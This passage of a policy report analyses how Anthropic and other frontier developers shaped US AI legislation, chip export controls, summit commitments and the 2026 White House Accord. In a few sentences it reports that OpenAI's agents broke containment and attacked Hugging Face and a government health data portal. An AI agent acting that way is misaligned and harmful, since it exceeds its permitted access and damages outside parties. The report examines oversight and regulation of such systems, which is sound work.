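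Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected more angrily. In posts that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. It seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so only the federal government could act. It also made the federal power very hard to use. Commerce would have to show why no alternative would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not be told to consider anything in favor of suspension.

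Alex Bores argued against Anthropic by citing its June framework, in which the company had written that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than state law, so by that standard it should not have preempted any state law.

Mowshowitz thought the timing made this worse. Republicans controlled Congress but seemed likely to lose at least the House in November. He thought Anthropic was helping them use their last chance to displace state laws, in return for some transparency and little enforcement.

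The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will. The company had reason to worry, because that June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock also saw a case for limiting powers that a hostile president could abuse. But a law that protects Anthropic from an unfair shutdown would also protect a reckless developer that should be shut down.

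Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that weekend in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He addressed four criticisms.

On preemption, Cimino said the draft already let states protect children and whistleblowers and kept liability under state common law. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't limit regulation. But he agreed to make the text clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He still defended the basic trade, which Mowshowitz still rejected.

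Cimino defended requiring a court order to block a model as a protection against abuse, and compared it to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He accepted that the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used the power, but he didn't promise to lower it. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

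Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. The government had used export controls for the June suspension, so whether the draft leaves them in place could matter a great deal to Anthropic.

Cimino said the risk thresholds came from California and didn't excuse companies from liability below them. He conceded it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz argued that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, since it killed nobody and didn't do $1 billion of damage. That criticism is stronger against the blocking power than against incident reporting because, by Cimino's account, a developer would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents had.

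**Updates since the summer's incidents.** Cimino pointed to that reporting duty and to the power to halt internal use, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Cimino admitted that Anthropic was still working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". The last point is odd, because the June framework had already proposed preventing evaluator shopping by assigning evaluators to companies.

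### The five principles of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November listed five principles for federal legislation. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes them in some detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would publicly disclose serious incidents.
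2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or auditors they license would test models. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed unacceptable risks.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** People from the government or licensed private organizations would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
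5. **Pacing.** A government agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent.

The table compares the October draft, Cimino's concessions and the November essay.

| Subject | October draft | What Cimino conceded | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Displaced in three areas | More room for states on evaluators and shutdown | States free to go further in most areas |
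| Who can block a model | A judge, at Commerce's request | Nothing specific | The government, through an administrative process |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Threshold may need changing | Unacceptable risk, or too few safeguards for the model's capabilities |
| Evaluators | Registered, and paid by the developer | Rules still in progress | Licensed or from the government, with employee-like access |
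| AI used to improve AI | No waiting period reported | Pacing policies still in progress | Wait of 60 to 90 days at first |

On most of these points Amodei ended up close to the critics. Bullock had asked for licensed auditors, Calvin had wanted an easier way to block models, and Bores had opposed letting a weak federal law preempt state laws. Amodei now wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz quoted this passage and strongly agreed with it. Amodei also wanted existing tort liability to continue, so that obeying the new rules wouldn't protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. Cimino had made a similar point in October, so the position on liability was not new.

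The criticism probably moved Anthropic, at least on preemption and auditors. Cimino started making concessions within days, about two weeks before the midterm elections, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Politics in Congress also influenced the company. Democrats, who mostly resist preemption, won both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, 11 days before Amodei endorsed one. Opposing her would have put Anthropic at odds with the party about to take control of Congress. The critics had less influence on the speed limit and pacing rules, since Amodei had called for slower development in September and Cimino had said Anthropic was trying to turn those ideas into policy.

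The critics needed to read the draft, which they could do only because somebody leaked it. They did not need a frontier model or a meeting with the congressional offices that had it. Anthropic had used its access to privately propose something it now considers too weak, and the correction came from these outside critics.

The new principles have critics too. Mowshowitz doubts that the law can define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the promised access. HotAir objects that the draft's computing threshold, about 1% of what current frontier models use, would burden smaller companies. But if the bill kept the framework's revenue and spending conditions, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would exempt small startups.

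The larger problem may be the agency that would set the pacing rules. Amodei suggested the government's AI testing centre, a small body without a permanent director. It would have to decide when Anthropic, which by HotAir's account had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, could train its next model.

### Congress in December 2026

At the start of December, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and Trahan was rewriting it. Her new version would preempt only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She had published a summary but not the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

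Some members of Congress want to go much further. After Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar said that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still opposes a ban.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. Their House majority should be enough to pass a federal floor there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who would have to sign the law, has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. Republicans could well demand a ceiling on state rules in return for their votes. Anthropic would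 then have to decide whether to accept the kind of trade that Cimino defended in October and Amodei moved away from six weeks later.

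## Developers and export controls

The US government decides which AI chips companies may sell to China. Anthropic has asked it for tighter limits, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has spent years asking for looser ones. The government's decisions show how much influence a seat at the table gives a frontier developer when a richer company opposes it.

### What the controls restrict

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. In October 2022 the Biden administration began restricting sales to China of the most powerful chips and the technology for making them. A year later it tightened the rules, partly to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

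Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by buying smuggled chips or by renting time on chips in other countries, which was legal until recently. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that renting supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

### Why some people count them as safety policy

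The argument for chip controls is that they give American developers more time, although they don't themselves make any American model safer. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise the Chinese projects would overtake them and run the same risks with less care. A longer lead would therefore allow more caution.

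Researchers put the American lead over China at roughly six months, according to Mint. Amodei's November proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If that delayed progress by its full length, it would use up a third to a half of the lead. Two or three such waits would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too.

An interviewer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked Amodei how he could support export controls after warning about an AI race. He answered that "the two things aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the US and China being equally matched. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the US could control.

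The controls could also help in negotiations, since the United States could offer to relax them if China accepted limits on dangerous AI. But this works only while a president can relax them. A permanent ban, which Anthropic now supports, would leave the United States with less to offer.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that companies will spend the extra time on caution, since nothing requires them to. A company with a longer lead could use it to go faster. Amodei's answer is to combine export controls with domestic regulation, though so far the United States has only the controls. He called the combination "the best of both worlds" in the November essay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

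### The case against controls

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that seeking an overwhelming lead could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to building AI that would give the United States lasting dominance, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects while they still could.

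Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI consists of, since a country can have the best model and still have fewer factories, less energy and worse robots. He sees a contradiction in Amodei's reasoning, too. Amodei warns that people may lose control of advanced AI, but when he writes about China he assumes that each government will stay in control of its own.

Controls could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Commentary in the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposed curbs "hostile" and "groundless", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). But existing controls haven't prevented all cooperation. The US and Chinese governments agreed to an AI dialogue that same month, while controls were in force.

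Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects on different grounds, arguing that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei replied in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that selling it chips gives it "a big boost" in the meantime, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). When Washington allowed some sales, the Chinese government restricted its own companies' purchases, which supports Amodei's position on dependence.

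Both men also have money at stake. Huang once put China's AI market at $50 billion. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, often with much cheaper models, and Wilcox (2026) accuses the company of bending policy toward its own interests. Tighter rules may also free up chips for American developers. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centers in Malaysia and its neighbors, largely for Chinese customers, and Mint expects the operators to look for American customers instead. Anthropic's financial interest makes its support for controls much weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than its delay in releasing Mythos, but it doesn't make the policy wrong.

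### Officials acted before developers campaigned

The first controls came out seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no product on the market. The idea for them came from officials and policy specialists. In 2021 a commission Congress set up on AI and national security recommended restricting chipmaking equipment. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no frontier developer ran a public campaign for controls. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had been studying how to restrict China's chip supply, and several later joined the Biden administration. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

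Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and then took that expertise to Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. In his Senate testimony, he criticized the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough.

If chip controls reduce the risk of catastrophe, the US government adopted one of its most important AI safety policies without a safety-motivated developer publicly asking for it. That would count against the claim that governments need frontier developers to tell them what to do.

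### Anthropic's defeats in 2025

Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* notes that Amodei began campaigning for stronger controls in January 2025 with an article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek made the controls "even more existentially important".

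Dario Amodei disclosed that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, a figure few professors would have known. This made DeepSeek's low costs look less like a breakthrough. But a reader quoted in *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether he was deliberately playing down DeepSeek's most important result.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and made it harder for Chinese companies to get them through other countries. Anthropic supported the rule in a submission that April and asked for lower limits on what some countries could buy without a license. Nvidia called the rule misguided. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Data centers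 then spread in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits, but Amodei wrote in his DeepSeek essay that the government should ban it too. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that they could resume.

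**The H200** is a more powerful chip, though not Nvidia's best. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra told senators that chips were the key to keeping China behind. That same week, Huang was in Washington to meet Trump and Republican senators. A measure that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips disappeared from the annual defense bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Later that month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

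Amodei then compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In January the Commerce Department published a rule allowing the sales case by case.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by then. In August Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centers at close to zero. Nvidia had defeated Anthropic in Washington, but its sales remained low largely because Beijing restricted the chips, as Anthropic had wanted Washington to do.

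### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's position was closer to Anthropic's in early 2025. In a submission to the White House that March, it proposed keeping the diffusion rule's tiers of countries but making it easier for friendly ones to buy American AI. By August, Altman was telling reporters his instinct was that keeping chips from China wouldn't work, because China would find workarounds or build its own factories. That brought him closer to Huang's view of what controls can achieve, though he still said he was worried about China, and his remark was not a statement of company policy.

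The change also came after the government had changed its own position. OpenAI proposed amending the rule while it was still due to take effect, and Altman voiced his doubts after Trump had dropped it. Altman may simply have changed his mind, but adjusting to each administration also protects a company's access to government.

### The open-models letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones and anyone could soon download. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is right, Anthropic's own models help China catch up, and building at the frontier shortens the lead that export controls are supposed to protect.

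Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Amodei wrote that less capable open models were "a public good" and that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. He again asked for tighter limits on chips. The letter was about models rather than chips, so OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its view of export controls.

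Refusing to sign hurt Anthropic politically because it let opponents such as Sacks present the company as the enemy of open models. It also weakened one of the best arguments for having a seat at the table, which is that a safety-motivated developer can break up the industry's united front. In this case, Nvidia brought together nearly the whole industry without Anthropic.

This harm is hard to separate from Anthropic's other disputes. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's own models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to a security flaw. Anthropic had disputed how serious the flaw was. The company had long supported export controls,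 but this evidently earned it little goodwill from the people who administer them.

Isolation doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money. Customers kept paying premium prices, and in November the company held an initial public offering that The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* calls the largest in history.

### The scandal and the rule of November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, has been under investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

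On 16 November, while Huang was out, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule. Companies now need a license to sell advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centers outside the United States also need one to rent more than the equivalent of about 200 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies. But the rule doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Virginia instead. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called this a huge loophole.

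The new rule did some of what Anthropic had wanted from the diffusion rule 18 months earlier. But the Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider thought officials who already wanted the rule had used the scandal to get it adopted. Anthropic's arguments may have helped persuade those officials, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

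Nvidia has since retreated. It stopped shipping the H200 to China, and on 30 November it said it would require some foreign data centers to use its location-checking software. It had earlier opposed a bill to make such checks compulsory. On the same day, Amodei asked Congress to put three bills into the defense bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, and a revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.
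- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China.

The bills were still pending in early December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

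### What Anthropic's seat was worth against Nvidia's

| Decision | Anthropic's request | Nvidia's request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Keep and tighten it | Drop it | Dropped |
| H20, 2025 | Ban sales | Allow sales | Halted, then allowed after three months |
| H200, December 2025 | Ban sales | Allow sales | Allowed case by case |
| Renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Block Chinese access | Warned that limits could hurt its business | Restricted outside the United States |
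| Chip bills, December 2026 | Pass three in the defense bill | Resisted them, then became more open to limits | Pending |

Nvidia won all three contests in 2025, and policy shifted only after a scandal unrelated to Anthropic. The two companies had fairly similar lobbying budgets, so spending on lobbying explains little of this. Huang was friendly with Trump, who wanted both sales and revenue, and told him he could have both. Representative Gregory Meeks has also raised Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. Anthropic had better models than Nvidia and an audience in the Senate, but the decision was Trump's, and he disagreed with Anthropic.

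Anthropic may have helped prevent a greater loosening of export controls. Nvidia's most advanced chips stayed banned throughout, and the government approved only about a quarter of the older chips that companies asked to sell. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio, members of both parties in Congress and former officials such as McGuire also wanted strict controls, and they didn't need a frontier model to argue for them. Crediting Anthropic with even this much would require evidence that it persuaded an official whom the others had not.

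If Congress passes the three bills, Anthropic will have got what it asked for, but the timing will make it hard to tell how much it contributed. One version of the defense bill had contained the AI Overwatch Act since July, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), and by the end of November House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text.

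## Developers at summits and in voluntary accords

Since 2023, frontier developers have attended AI summits and White House meetings and have signed several of the resulting statements. Most of these statements are voluntary, so they include only what their signatories will accept, whereas a legislature can impose a duty on a company that objects to it. If a government wants every major developer to sign, the most reluctant one can decide how strict the text is.

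### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies made eight commitments, including to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protect their model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those the companies had already released. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) analyzes the commitments but omits one, to use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, because it is so general.

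Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific review that governments commissioned at the first AI summit, cites a study that found companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights. Grades based on disclosure may understate companies' security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses.

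The six included Anthropic, but also Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which weren't founded to reduce AI's risks. Membership in the Forum therefore predicted compliance better than a safety mission did. Size may explain some of this, since large companies can afford staff to write up what they do. There is also no evidence that Anthropic made the promises stricter. The White House had no law to compel developers, so it needed the biggest ones to agree, and it would have asked OpenAI and Google for much the same promises if Anthropic hadn't existed.

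### Bletchley Park and testing by governments

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two professors who had testified beside Amodei that July. Diplomats had negotiated the declaration beforehand, so the guests had little chance to change it.

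Developers contributed more to two other results. Before the summit, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. In his speech, Amodei presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then six weeks old, as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. On the second day, the main developers and a group of governments that did not include China agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

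Developers were slow to act on the testing promise. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers, including Anthropic, had not yet let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so two months later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI followed that December with o1.

Britain needed developers' cooperation to begin this testing because it had no legal power to demand their models. Having the companies involved helped because they owned the models, not because of their advice. A government that wants to test the most widely used models has to invite whoever makes them, including companies that care little about safety. A safety-motivated developer would add something by giving access first and shaming the others into following, but in this case Google DeepMind gave access before Anthropic did.

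### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Chinese government declined to sign the summit's main declaration, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company commitments.

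The Seoul commitments offer the strongest support for the claim that developers strengthened an international text. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Without those examples, governments might have settled for a vaguer promise to be careful. But the commitments share the frameworks' main weakness, which is that each company chooses its own thresholds.

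*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) explains that companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) came out in September 2024, only four companies had published one: the three whose policies had inspired the text and the startup Magic. More than half of the twelve companies that eventually had frameworks announced them in 2025, many in the days around the deadline.

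By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had still published nothing, so at most twelve (60%) met the deadline. The twelve include xAI, which had only a draft ready for Paris and did not finish it until August. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Seventeen Chinese developers had made similar promises at home, so some of them may have thought a second document unnecessary.

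Publishing a framework is also an easy test to pass. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, based partly on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and gave all twelve low scores. They accept that this may be natural for a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A regulator couldn't predict from such a framework what the company would do with a dangerous model.

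The promise to stop has fared worst. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it had signed in Seoul. It may not have broken the letter of the Seoul commitments, which leave each company a lot of freedom. In any case, no government could enforce them, and no other signatory had much interest in complaining.

### Paris and New Delhi

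France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and broadened it to cover investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement contains very little about catastrophic risk and was signed by about 60 countries, including India, which co-chaired the meeting, and China.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

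Amodei agreed more with the second view. He called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to security risks and to how fast AI was advancing. He had been invited, governments knew his opinion, and Anthropic's models were among the best in the world, but none of this changed the text. France had already decided it wanted investment, and the Trump administration had already decided it wanted fewer rules, before Amodei objected.

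In his speech, Vance also replied directly to the seat-at-the-table argument. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. An official who thinks this way will trust a developer less for building AI. But Paris is only weak evidence that outsiders would have done better. Bengio and nearly a hundred other experts had published a long report on AI's risks less than two weeks before the summit, and the final statement reflected their concerns no more than Amodei's.

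Most developers were happy for the Paris summit to discuss investment, and the company that didn't get its way wanted more discussion of danger. So Paris also doesn't show that governments ignored developers in general.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Altman and Amodei spoke there. Altman suggested that the world might need a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

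More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. They could agree because it was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Developers separately promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both promises are useful, especially for people who don't speak English, but neither would stop a dangerous model.

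Company executives were invited to all four summits, even as catastrophic risk moved down the agenda. Developers' access therefore can't have put the subject at the top in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had made it a personal priority, and the hosts of later summits had other priorities.

### The G7 and the Security Council

Developers also appeared at the G7 meeting in June 2026. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies that can issue joint statements but can't make law. Its main contribution to AI safety is the voluntary code of conduct for developers that it issued in October 2023, which has much in common with the White House commitments of that year.

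In September Altman and Amodei went to New York to brief the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. A briefing does not commit governments to anything, but the council can also pass resolutions that bind every member state, which the G7 and the summits cannot. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. They include the United States and China, so a resolution on frontier AI would need the consent of the two governments that compete hardest over it.

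A person doesn't have to run an AI company to give such a briefing. When the council first discussed AI, in July 2023, it heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio briefed it in September 2025. Two rival chief executives giving the same warning probably get more news coverage than a professor, and this warning came a few weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But by early December it had not led to any binding measures. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI.

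### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Amodei had asked for coordination with China in his essay of 12 September, and he later applauded the announcement.

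Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported at the time, so the timing alone does not show that Amodei got his way within two weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the aim was a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. An earlier precedent was Xi and Biden's 2024 agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

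Anthropic may also have influenced officials by building a dangerous model and saying it was dangerous. According to the same report, its Mythos model drew attention to the danger of AI-assisted hacking, and officials may have wanted talks partly because Mythos alarmed them. OpenAI's model would presumably have caused the same alarm some months later.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI had recently provided an example unintentionally, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and, according to Australia, a government health data portal. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law,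 so developers would support the channel more by helping to pass one than by praising the channel.

Progress since then has been modest. Bessent said in a 10 November speech that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.

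Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

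Governments' own aims explain most of this. Each side wants to avoid a crisis neither intended, and each wants to win. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be near the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A developer will often appear influential when its requests match what a government already wants. Amodei had asked for cooperation on safety together with strict chip controls, and by late November he had some of both. But the Trump administration had started on cooperation before he asked, and it adopted the controls because of a scandal at Nvidia.

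### The White House Accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord says that each company should have four layers of oversight and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

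| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process by 31 December and have minimum standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let it assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
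| Committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January |

Much of this was familiar. All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, which already included outside testing. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed in 2023 but were not part of the Accord. The new parts are the board committee and an auditor who checks the company's controls as well as its models.

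The Accord is probably the clearest case of a developer's proposal making it into an agreement with the White House. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and it asked every company for outside assessment. Without Amodei's offer, the companies might well have signed an agreement that didn't include outsiders. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had suggested in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, called the Accord "a significant positive step".

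The Accord is weaker than Amodei's offer, though. It asks for an "auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify, as his offer does, what that person may see. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose the assessor it is most comfortable with. The Accord had to satisfy Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well as Anthropic, so it was always likely to be vaguer than Anthropic's own promise.

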